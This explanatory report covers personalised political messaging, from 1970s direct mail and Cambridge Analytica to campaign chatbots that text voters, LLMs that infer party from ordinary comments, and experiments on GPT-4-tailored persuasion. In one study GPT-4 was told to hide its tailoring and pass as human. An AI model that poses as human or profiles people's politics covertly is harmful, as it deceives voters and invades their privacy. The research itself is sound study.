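# Personalised political messaging at scale: civic engagement and negative campaigning

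## What personalised political messaging is and why it is disputed

Personalised political messaging means sending voters different political messages depending on what the sender knows about each of them. Parties, candidates and advocacy groups do it by post, by phone, on the doorstep and online. They have also recently begun to use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can write messages and hold conversations. With an LLM, a small staff can produce thousands of versions of a message or answer thousands of voters at once.

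Personalised messages can range from practical voting information to misleading attacks, as in this hypothetical example. A retired woman in Philadelphia speaks Vietnamese at home and depends on a local clinic. In the last week of October, a campaign texts her the address and opening hours of her polling place in Vietnamese. Two days later, the same campaign uses the same database and language model to text her that the opposing candidate will close her clinic. The opponent once voted for a smaller health budget but has never proposed closing any clinic. The campaign chose this attack because its data suggest that she worries about losing her care. Her neighbour, who seems to worry about crime, gets a different attack.

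Both texts involve targeting, or choosing who receives a message, and tailoring, or changing the content to suit the person or group receiving it. Microtargeting combines the two, using data on individuals or small groups. The polling-place text is meant to achieve mobilisation, which is getting people to act on views they already hold, for example by voting. The clinic text is meant to achieve persuasion, which is changing what someone thinks or whom they prefer. It might instead make her so sick of both candidates that she doesn't vote, which would be demobilisation whether or not the campaign intended it.

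The clinic text is also negative campaigning, because it criticises an opponent instead of promoting the sender. It is misinformation too, which means a false or misleading claim, whatever the sender's intent. A fabricated recording of the candidate promising to shut the clinic would be a deepfake, which is synthetic audio, image or video showing a real person saying or doing something they did not.

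A negative message can be true. An advertisement that accurately reports an incumbent's vote against a popular bill is negative, but it gives voters useful information. Positive messages can also be false, as when a candidate invents a war record. Evidence about negative messages therefore does not necessarily apply to false ones.

A message made with AI is not necessarily personalised. A deepfake posted for a whole country is the same for everyone, while a volunteer who reads up on a street before knocking on its doors is personalising without AI. Even narrow targeting can involve little tailoring. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign used "dark posts", Facebook advertisements invisible to anyone outside the chosen audience, to tell Black Americans that Hillary Clinton was racist. But Baldwin-Philippi points out in *Data campaigning* (2019) that Trump was tweeting similar things at the time and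 that the campaign ran a national advertisement on the same topic.

### From direct mail to language models

In autumn 1978 the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie had the names and addresses of about fifteen million likely donors to conservative causes on three thousand rolls of magnetic tape. *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022) treats his business as an origin of big-data politics. Viguerie used computers to turn the tapes into letters with a simulated personal touch, on abortion, gun control or the Panama Canal treaties, and hundreds of thousands of people sent back cheques for $10, $15 or $25. The trade's two principles were "personalization" and "selectivity", now called tailoring and targeting. The letters bypassed editors and the federal regulator that oversaw radio and television, so the worry about political messages that outsiders never see dates back at least to the 1970s.

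Most campaigns were slow to follow. Around 2000 they still judged a voter's loyalties by party affiliation and how the precinct had voted, and judged the likelihood of turning out by how often the person had voted before. A "3 of 4 voter" had voted in three of the last four general elections. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers (2014) attribute the later change to cheap storage and computing, a 2002 federal law that required states to keep electronic records of who had voted, and the national parties' creation of their own databases. In their view, the biggest obstacle had been that few political consultants thought statistically.

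By 2008 Barack Obama's campaign had given every voter in the country one score for how likely they were to vote and another for how likely they were to support him. MIT Technology Review's *How Obama's Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012) reports that call centres conducted 5,000 to 10,000 short interviews a week in each battleground state. Analysts looked for patterns linking the answers to as many as a thousand facts about each voter, and used those patterns to predict the views of people who hadn't been called. The campaign updated its scores weekly, while John McCain's campaign ran its model only once in most states.

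In 2012 the Obama team also ran experiments. It randomly assigned voters to receive different series of letters, then surveyed them to see whose views had changed. Older women thought better of the administration's health policies after reminders about preventive care, and younger women did after hearing about contraceptive coverage. Messages on equal pay and women's health had the most effect on voters with support scores of only 20 and 40 per cent, whom a traditional campaign would not have contacted.

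It is unclear how much all this contributed to Obama's victory. He led Mitt Romney for almost the entire race. David Nickerson, who directed the 2012 campaign's experiments, told The Intercept (2015) that nobody could quantify the value big data had added. He and Rogers claim in their paper that data analysis changed campaigns less than television did in the 1960s, but that it could decide a close contest.

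Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's primary campaign and then for Trump's in 2016, made much larger claims. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had built a Facebook personality quiz. Some 300,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan used their "likes" to predict personality traits such as neuroticism and openness, and his company sold the results, which eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm could then tailor a message on an issue such as gun rights to the recipient's personality.

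The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to find out what the firm had done. The firm's methods were mostly standard and ran on freely available software. Its marketing claim to hold over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults "may have been an exaggeration". Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and some of its staff doubted them. The ICO could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in a specific part of any campaign, and it found no involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries.

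Kogan himself was dismissive of the data. According to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*, he said that the app had identified all five personality traits correctly for about 1 per cent of users and had got all five wrong for about 6 per cent. He had an obvious interest in making the data look useless, but the political scientist Eitan Hersh (2018), who had no such interest, reached a similar view in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*. He told a US Senate committee that campaign models predicting which voters are Black or Hispanic are wrong 25 to 30 per cent of the time, and that personality is harder to predict than race. He also objected to the firm's definition of a persuadable voter as someone likely to vote whose preference the campaign did not know, since such a voter may already have decided. Hersh knew of no experiment, from the firm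 or from Facebook, showing that the targeting had worked, though he stressed how much remained unknown.

On the other side, Andrews (2018), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that the researchers who had warned about abuses of Facebook data also had evidence that psychological profiling works. The two positions are compatible, because a technique can work in a researcher's test and still fail when a firm with poor predictions uses it.

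Language models can write messages that people previously had to write themselves, and can answer voters' questions, which a letter could not. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, became the first to use an AI robocaller that could converse, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. It was an early campaign chatbot, a language model that a political sender uses to converse with voters by text, web or voice. The same essay describes a Republican firm, Push Digital Group, that set out to generate hundreds of variants of an advertisement automatically, and a progressive group that claims AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third. It calls these uses an incremental step in the long computerisation of campaigning, which seems right for the drafting but less obviously right for the conversations.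 By the 2026 midterms, automated texting and AI-made attack advertisements were in use.

### Promises and threats

*Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2018) sets out hopes and fears that still fit most of the debate. People who see promise in the practice expect campaigns to talk to voters more about what those voters care about. Someone who ignores politics because it never seems to concern her may pay attention to a message about her own bus route. They hope such messages will get more people to take part in campaigns and to vote.

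Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner who investigated Cambridge Analytica, shared some of this hope when she closed the case. In her letter to Parliament, she called digital campaign techniques "positive developments" because they let parties engage communities that traditional campaigning cannot reach. She added the condition that citizens must be able to trust how campaigns use their data.

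Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn that a party could misleadingly present itself as a different one-issue party to different individuals. One voter might see a party focused on the environment while her neighbour sees one focused on low taxes, and neither learns what the party would do first in office. They also worry about privacy, since microtargeting requires monitoring what people do online, and about campaigns that manipulate some voters and ignore others.

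Other critics worry about public debate as a whole, because citizens have less in common to argue about if everyone sees a separate campaign. The evidence for this is limited. Baldwin-Philippi cites a British study which found that major campaigns could target narrowly but mostly repeated the themes of their national advertising. The study predates language models that can write a different message for each voter, so it is weak evidence of what campaigns do now.

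Many of these hopes and fears, such as reviving participation or manipulating the electorate, depend on the messages having an effect. The privacy objection does not, because collecting a voter's data without her knowledge may wrong her even if the resulting advertisement fails to influence her. Similarly, a party that presents itself in incompatible ways to two neighbours is deceiving them whether or not either changes her vote. Baldwin-Philippi warns that regulation based on the assumption that these messages have powerful effects can neglect privacy, discrimination and transparency.

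### How researchers measure an effect

Election results are weak evidence of whether a message worked, because too much else happens in a campaign. Clicks are not much better evidence, because a campaign that shows two versions of an advertisement to similar audiences learns which one people click on, but not whether either changed their minds. People's ratings of how persuasive they find a message are also a poor measure, since they rarely track its effect on opinions, according to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025).

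The standard answer is a randomised experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a message or not. With enough people the groups will be nearly alike in age, party, temper and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The estimated effect is then a subtraction:

effect = average outcome in the message group − average outcome in the comparison group

In their first study, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people online and tried to raise support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A placebo group watched an unrelated video, another group watched a teacher make the case, and two more discussed it with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, the chatbots raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.363 points over the placebo. The standard error, which measures how far chance in assigning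 people to groups could have shifted the result, was 0.027, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.42. Five weeks later the effect among those who answered again was 0.206, so the result also depends on when it is measured.

The choice of comparison also matters. The teacher's video scored 0.349 against the same placebo, which is statistically indistinguishable from the chatbots. The study therefore supports the claim that the chatbot persuaded people, but not that it persuaded them better than a video. Similarly, to find out whether personalisation helps, researchers have to compare a tailored message with an untailored one, since comparing it with no message shows only whether the message had an effect.

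Researchers often report effects in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 43% is 3 pp, though a consultant might prefer to call it a 7.5% increase in the number of supporters. In Chen and colleagues' study, both the video and the chatbots raised agreement with the college-fees proposal by about 13 pp.

That is a large number, but it comes from a survey experiment, in which people have agreed to take part and the researchers make sure they see the message. In a field experiment, researchers send messages to voters during their daily lives, when most of them have other things to do. Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure only the second step. If a conversation shifts opinion by 13 percentage points among those who have it, but only one in fifty of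 the voters a campaign texts will reply, the average effect across everyone texted is about a quarter of a point. This assumes that the people who reply are as easy to persuade as the people in the survey.

Field experiments work well for studying turnout in the United States, where whether someone voted is public record. In 1998 the Yale political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned voters in New Haven to get a nonpartisan reminder by mail, by phone or in person, and checked which group's turnout rose most. But how someone voted is secret, so researchers studying persuasion have to survey people afterwards, and many won't answer. Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. Where turnout is around 50 per cent, reliably detecting a change of 1 percentage point takes about 40,000 voters in each group, and detecting half a point takes four times as many. A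 field experiment that reports no effect may have been too small to detect one.

That excuse is weaker when many experiments agree. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and found that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They ran nine more and again found an average of zero. This does not necessarily contradict the 13 pp from the survey, because the studies used different questions and settings. By the autumn of an election year, most voters know which party's candidate they prefer, but probably far fewer have a settled opinion about college fees for undocumented immigrants.

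## How a campaign chooses its audience and produces the messages

Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero, but some voters may respond to a campaign's message while others are put off by it. One of the rare exceptions they found was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. A campaign therefore has good reason to consider whom to contact before considering what to tell them.

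### From the voter file to a score

In the United States, the process starts with the voter file, a list based on state records of who is registered, where they live and which elections they voted in. Some states also record party registration, though Wisconsin doesn't.

Parties and commercial firms add phone numbers and consumer data to voter lists. Christine Sinicki, who chairs the Milwaukee County Democratic Party, told Media Milwaukee that campaigns can pay a base fee, plus a charge that depends on the number of calls, to hire companies that have already bought voters' contact details. Wisconsin is one of many states that let anyone obtain voter data, including data brokers. European law restricts these practices much more.

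A voter file doesn't record voters' opinions, so the campaign estimates them from a survey, as Obama's analysts did in 2008. It then gives each voter a support score and a turnout score, usually from 0 to 100. If the model is good, about 80 in every 100 voters with a support score of 80 will favour the candidate. The model can still be wrong about any one voter, often for ordinary reasons, such as a recent move or a phone number that now belongs to the voter's son.

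This work used to require specialists, whom small campaigns could rarely afford. The University of California, Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026) quotes Louis DeSipio, an elections expert at the university, who thinks AI could help people decide whether to run for a school board or city council. Candidates in these races seldom have high-powered consultants, and they need to know early where to spend their time.

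### Why the strongest supporter may be the wrong person to contact

Support and turnout scores predict what a voter will do. They don't predict what difference a message would make, which is what a campaign with a limited budget needs to know. Statisticians call that difference uplift:

u(x) = P(desired act | contacted, x) − P(desired act | not contacted, x)

Here x is everything the campaign knows about the voter, and each P is the probability that a voter like that does what the campaign wants, with or without the contact. In the following example, the campaign wants votes for its candidate, and the four voters are invented.

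| Voter | Support score | Chance of voting for the candidate if not contacted | Chance if contacted | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a loyal supporter who always votes | 98 | 96% | 94% | −2 pp |
| Dev, a supporter who rarely votes | 85 | 30% | 36% | +6 pp |
| Marta, undecided, who nearly always votes | 50 | 48% | 50% | +2 pp |
| Carl, an opponent who always votes | 3 | 3% | 3% | 0 pp |

A campaign that ranked these people by support would text Ruth first. But Ruth was going to vote for the candidate anyway, so a text can gain the campaign almost nothing and might irritate her so much that she stays at home. Texting a thousand people like Ruth would lose the campaign 20 votes, while texting a thousand like Dev would gain it 60.

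The irritation in this example is realistic, although the size of its effect is made up. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, was getting up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Even when texts cost very little, sending them to voters with negative uplift hurts the campaign, because the texts make those voters less likely to do what it wants. The low cost may still tempt a campaign to text everyone.

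The campaign also has to define the desired act carefully, as Carl's case shows. His uplift is zero because a text won't win his vote. If he supported the other side but often forgot to vote, the text might remind him to turn out, and the formula as set up here would miss that loss. A campaign can fix this by counting a vote for the other side as minus one.

Uplift is much harder to estimate than support, because Ruth either gets the text or doesn't, and nobody can observe what she would have done otherwise. The campaign has to run a randomised experiment, then compare contacted and uncontacted voters who resemble each other. To get separate estimates for people like Dev and people like Marta, it needs tens of thousands of each. Few state or local campaigns have anything close to that, so many presumably rely on rules of thumb.

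One such rule is that contact raises turnout less among people who were already likely to vote. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes two letter-writing programmes whose results fit this rule. The "Social" letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where 33 per cent would have voted anyway. The "Political" letters went to a group where 69 per cent would have voted anyway, and their estimated effect was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The letters also differed, so the audience may not explain the whole gap.

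The 69 per cent turnout is surprising because Vote Forward had chosen people whom its models rated relatively unlikely to vote in off-year elections. The group says the money and media attention around the race had already mobilised them. Turnout scores based on low-profile elections can be badly wrong when a race attracts that much attention.

### Inferring politics from ordinary conversation

Campaigns can also fill in a missing score by using a language model to guess someone's politics from what they write. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from two websites. On Debate.org, 3,511 users had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose about 1,000 people whose comments were popular in a conservative forum and about 1,000 whose comments were popular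 in a Democratic one. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each Reddit user from across the site, including forums unrelated to politics.

The researchers asked two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to guess a writer's party from a single text and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They measured success with the F1 score. For Republicans, this combines the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican with the share of Republicans that the model labels correctly. The researchers did the same for Democrats and averaged the two scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

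GPT-4o did only modestly better than chance when guessing from single texts, scoring 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. It did much better when the researchers combined its guesses about the same person. The best method was usually to take a majority vote among the texts on which the model was most confident. GPT-4o then scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit using only texts from non-political categories. With political texts the scores were 0.75 and 0.83, so on Reddit a person's non-political comments were nearly as revealing as their political ones.

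On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.74) were almost as useful for inferring a writer's politics as arguments about politics, while those about sports, music, fashion and films were less useful. The models were more confident about texts containing words that have acquired partisan associations, such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". Texts were classed as "non-political" by the category of the discussion, so some could still have contained political remarks, but accuracy remained strong after Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that looked political.

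These results probably overstate how well a campaign could infer voters' politics, because everyone in the sample was a Republican or a Democrat, and the Reddit users were committed enough to win approval in a partisan forum. The sample did not include undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to find and whose politics are presumably harder to infer. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The method also needs no specially collected training data, unlike Cambridge Analytica's.

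A campaign would still have to connect a pseudonymous Reddit account to a name in the voter file, which is often difficult. It can match replies to its own text messages directly, because each reply comes from a phone number already in the file. Even then, knowing someone's party is not enough to determine her uplift, since Ruth and Dev would both be classified as supporters.

### Writing and testing the variants

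A campaign addressing six issues in five languages for four age groups needs 120 messages. Few campaigns had the staff to write that many. ABC News' *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads* reports that by 2024 Parscale, the digital strategist of Trump's 2016 campaign, was offering software that used AI to help generate customised emails and gauge voter sentiment. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm that generates hundreds of advertisement variants, also uses AI to help with targeting and data analysis, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

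Translation may be the most useful part of this. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), from Higher Ground Labs, an investor in Democratic campaign technology, describes a tool that supporters used in California's primary for governor. A supporter could send a friend the campaign's English message on WhatsApp in Spanish or Hindi. Writing the messages is now easy, but somebody still has to check 120 of them for errors, including those in languages that nobody in the office reads. Being able to produce tailored versions also doesn't show that they persuade better than a single good message.

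Campaigns can choose between variants by showing them to random groups of survey respondents and comparing the answers. In *From Risk to Winning Strategy*, Grow Progress credits its own rapid tests with helping a progressive group, A Better Wisconsin Together, during the state's 2025 Supreme Court election. The group's side won, but this is weak evidence that the tests helped, because vendors publish few case studies about clients who lost.

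Some campaigns now question simulated voters instead of real ones. These are AI agents that each play a person of a given age, religion, region and so on, and answer in that role. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republicans use Aaru, a company whose platform simulates the voters of a particular area and predicts how they will respond to an advertisement. They also use MiroFish, where a campaign can load polls and news stories and then ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war would affect voters. Republicans who have used Aaru told Axios that it models an electorate well and is much faster and cheaper than polling.

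Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated survey data with the results of 14 Senate races. The simulations missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages taken on the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. A polling average is also harder to beat than the single poll a campaign might otherwise have bought. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that simulations can already replace polls.

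A simulation's accuracy at forecasting election margins is weaker evidence of how well it can choose between advertisements, which is the use that matters most here. An election result shows whether a forecast margin was right, but a campaign can learn which of two advertisements would have moved more voters only by running the experiment with real people that it was trying to avoid. A simulation could be poor at forecasting margins and still rank advertisements correctly, or the reverse. If a simulated rural churchgoer answers as a typical one would, the simulation may also miss the unusual churchgoers who are open to changing their minds, and these are the people the campaign is looking for.

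People in the business are divided over simulated respondents. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) accepts that they may offer some useful predictions but considers them fundamentally different from human beings. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, has studied when parties can justifiably use simulated focus groups at all. The title of his team's paper, *Fake Plastic Voters*, suggests some scepticism.

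### How a platform changes the audience

A campaign can send a letter or text to a particular address or phone number, but when it advertises online, it selects an audience and the platform's delivery algorithm determines who in that audience sees the advertisement. Each time an advertising space opens on someone's screen, the platform runs an automatic auction. The result depends on how much each advertiser will pay and on the platform's estimate of how likely that person is to respond to each advertisement. Two people in the same target audience can therefore have very different chances of seeing the same advertisement.

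For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements with content from opposing campaigns, including those of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and aimed them at the same audiences. Facebook showed each side's advertisements mainly to people its systems predicted already agreed with that side, even when the researchers were trying to reach a politically mixed group. Reaching the other side's supporters also cost more.

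Users' reactions might have caused the skew, so the researchers also ran advertisements that looked neutral and identical to everyone. These linked to web pages that Facebook's software, but not users, would identify as a particular candidate's site. The skew persisted, which suggests that it came from the platform's own prediction of who would find the content relevant.

For a campaign trying to persuade, this is much like the mistake of ranking voters by support. The campaign may ask to reach Ruth, Dev, Marta and Carl, but pay mostly to reach Ruth. A voter whom Facebook has classed as a Democrat may also see few Republican ads, even if Republicans want to reach her. Facebook has changed its systems since 2019, so the skew could be much larger or smaller today.

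### Texting a million people in Wisconsin

Text messages appeal to campaigns partly because they avoid the delivery algorithm. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that he expected every House and Senate campaign in 2026 to send them. But Apple and others now filter some unsolicited texts out of the main inbox, and many voters have learned to ignore the rest.

Convos, a company founded in 2025, hopes to get round this by starting conversations. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos prepares an AI agent using the candidate's biography, policies and event details, which the client supplies. The voter then receives a short text, which usually ends in a question. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person writes this first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos's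 chief executive, Tom Carroll, says that the agent answers within 30 seconds in any language. Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the first text, and its system stops messaging people who ask it to.

The best-documented use so far came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group independent of the candidates' campaigns, hired Convos to help the liberal judge Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted voters it had identified as "undecided". One message offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and made clear that a "virtual assistant" would reply. Carroll said the assistant differed from ChatGPT because it relied only on data from Defend Our Courts. That limits what it can make up, but it also means that voters got answers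 based on one side's material.

The group says more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9 per cent, responded. Deseret News similarly reports more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Neither outlet reports the cost. If a text cost five cents, 1.1 million would cost $55,000, or about $5.50 per conversation.

Wisconsin has between three and four million registered voters, so the group had classed more than a quarter of them as undecided. That classification is open to Hersh's objection to Cambridge Analytica, that voters whose preferences a campaign doesn't know may have made up their minds long ago.

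Taylor won by a wide margin, but we can't tell from her victory whether the texts helped. Neither outlet mentions that the group left out similar voters for comparison. Even if one conversation in ten had won Taylor an extra vote, which is a generous assumption, the conversations would have added only about 1,000 votes, equal to less than 0.1% of the people texted. The texts may also have influenced people who read them but didn't reply, either toward Taylor or away from her.

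Other vendors report higher response rates, though their figures should be treated with some caution. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to its texts, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those continue for ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one per hundred texts. These statements could both be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if it counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

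Subtext, which sells a texting product called IONCandidate with the AI company aKillion, claims a peak response rate of 4.77 per cent. In one fundraising effort of nearly 71,000 texts, the rate was 2 per cent, or about 1,400 replies. The company says that nearly 14 per cent of those who "engaged" became donors and that they made 115 contributions. But 14 per cent of 1,400 would be almost 200 donors. The figures would be consistent if about 600 of the replies were requests to stop, which would still be below the 1 per cent opt-out rate the company reports. A response is not necessarily a conversation, so a campaign comparing vendors should ask what each one counts as a response.

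Older texting firms also have objections. Justice told Javaid that he doesn't think it's ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, worries that voters could get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men sell competing services. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks AI texting might help turnout but sees little point in using AI to "rescue channels that people already hate".

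### The replies become data

A voter who replies tells the campaign something it would otherwise have to guess. Subtext says that IONCandidate adds every exchange to the individual's voter file and uses them to build new audiences. If the woman in Philadelphia asks a campaign's chatbot about her clinic, the campaign no longer needs a model to predict that she cares about it. It can put her in a group of voters worried about health care and choose her next message accordingly, though she may not realise that her question would be used this way.

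Convos also tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often. According to Higher Ground Labs, some campaigns similarly use AI to summarise canvassers' conversations with voters and improve their targeting. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported after the midterms that the data AI companies had gathered would help them target future advertisements at very specific audiences.

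If only one voter in a hundred replies, the campaign learns a lot about people willing to engage with a chatbot and little about anyone else. It can safely use a reply to update what it knows about that voter. Using the replies to revise every voter's scores is riskier, because the people who stayed silent may have different concerns.

### Which campaigns use these tools

Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. Axios cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 64 per cent of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49 per cent of Democratic consultants. Higher Ground Labs, also using the association's data, puts the gap at roughly 20 points. It mentions another survey in which 87 per cent of campaigners and strategists used AI every day. That is well above the association's figure for either party, so the estimates of overall use are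 less trustworthy than the direction of the gap.

Wilson attributes the difference to Democrats' concerns about AI's effects on the environment, jobs and unions. Axios also found worries about privacy. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

Republicans are not the only ones who use campaign chatbots, despite the gap in general use. The Wisconsin programme supported a liberal judge. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, decided to text voters with chatbots although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". He was running a difficult race in a heavily Republican state, and he saw the chatbots as another way to make people feel that his campaign was listening to them.

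## Whether fitting a message to the person makes it more persuasive

Information about a voter can help a campaign decide whether to contact her, and it can also help the campaign decide what to tell her. Writing her a special message is worthwhile only if it persuades her more than the best message the campaign could have sent to everyone. Across a whole audience, the benefit is:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each person gets their best message − average effect of the best single message

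Suppose half the audience is young and half is old, and a campaign has two messages. Message A raises support by 4 percentage points among the young and 1 among the old, while message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone raises overall support by 2.5 points. Sending A to the young and B to the old raises it by 4, so tailoring adds 1.5 points.

Now suppose message A moves the young by 4 and the old by 3, while message B moves the young by 2 and the old by 1. A is the best message for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing over sending everyone A. The young are still easier to persuade than the old, but tailoring helps only if different people have different best messages.

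The formula also assumes that the campaign knows who is young. If the campaign guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time, A and B in the original example move people by an average of 3.1 points, and the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.6. If it guesses at random, the gain disappears.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues came close to measuring this formula directly in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed video advertisements to more than 23,000 people online. Some advertisements were about the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and others about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Each person saw one advertisement or, in the control group, only basic information about the policy. The researchers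 could then see which advertisement worked best overall, and they trained a machine-learning model to predict which would work best for a particular kind of person.

In the next phase, they assigned over 5,000 people to a control group or to see the best advertisement overall, one picked at random, or the one the model had picked for them. The model's choices were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the best advertisement overall. For example, if that advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, a 70 per cent improvement would add 1.4 points.

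Most of this advantage came from the immigration bill, where the targeted advertisements were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even random advertisements changed opinions on basic income.

Tailoring messages to several personal characteristics worked no better than tailoring them to one. The researchers let the model use between one and four, such as party, age and moral values. This weakens the case for buying thousands of data points on each voter, since many campaigns already know a voter's party. But the 23,000 people in the experiment were spread over many advertisements, so few people in a narrow group, such as older conservative women, saw any particular one. A larger experiment might find that the extra data helps.

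Tappin and colleagues also tested choosing which issue to raise with each person, as the hypothetical campaign in Philadelphia did when it texted one woman about her clinic and her neighbour about crime. Here they found no evidence that targeting was more persuasive than showing everyone one good, pretested advertisement, though it was more persuasive than showing people untested ones.

Even the gain on immigration may be hard to reproduce in a real campaign, because a political campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling widgets, by contrast, learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting.

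### Messages written by a language model

The machine-learning model in that study chose among advertisements whose effects the researchers had measured. A language model can instead write a new message from a description of the reader. This is much cheaper than testing advertisements on 23,000 people, but it relies on the model's prediction of what will convince such a reader.

An early paper, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024), matched political advertisements to people's personalities and found that people rated the matching ones as slightly more persuasive. Two of its four studies showed that generative AI could produce and check such advertisements automatically. The researchers estimated from a simulation that showing 100,000 people a well-matched advertisement instead of one with a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 of them,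 or 11,405 if the change was from the worst match to the best.

In those figures, "persuaded" means that someone rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which she can do without changing her mind about anything. The figures also measure the advantage over an advertisement that suits her badly, rather than over a good general one that the campaign could have sent instead. The advantage seems fairly robust, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it persisted despite pop-up warnings.

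*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than its non-personalised ones. The seven sub-studies covered marketing, political appeals and health messages, and had 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each on average.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test and measured opinions on policy. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4, the best public model at the time, then wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of four issues. Most people got a message tailored to between one and nine of their answers. Others got a generic message, or one tailored to facts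 that were wrong for them. A control group read nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to hide the tailoring and try to pass as human.

The effects below are in percentage points of support, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
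| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic messages outperformed the tailored ones by 1.37 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The published statistics imply that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain from tailoring is roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small benefit on these issues, but a large one would be very surprising.

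Each additional fact about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers also looked for differences by five other traits.

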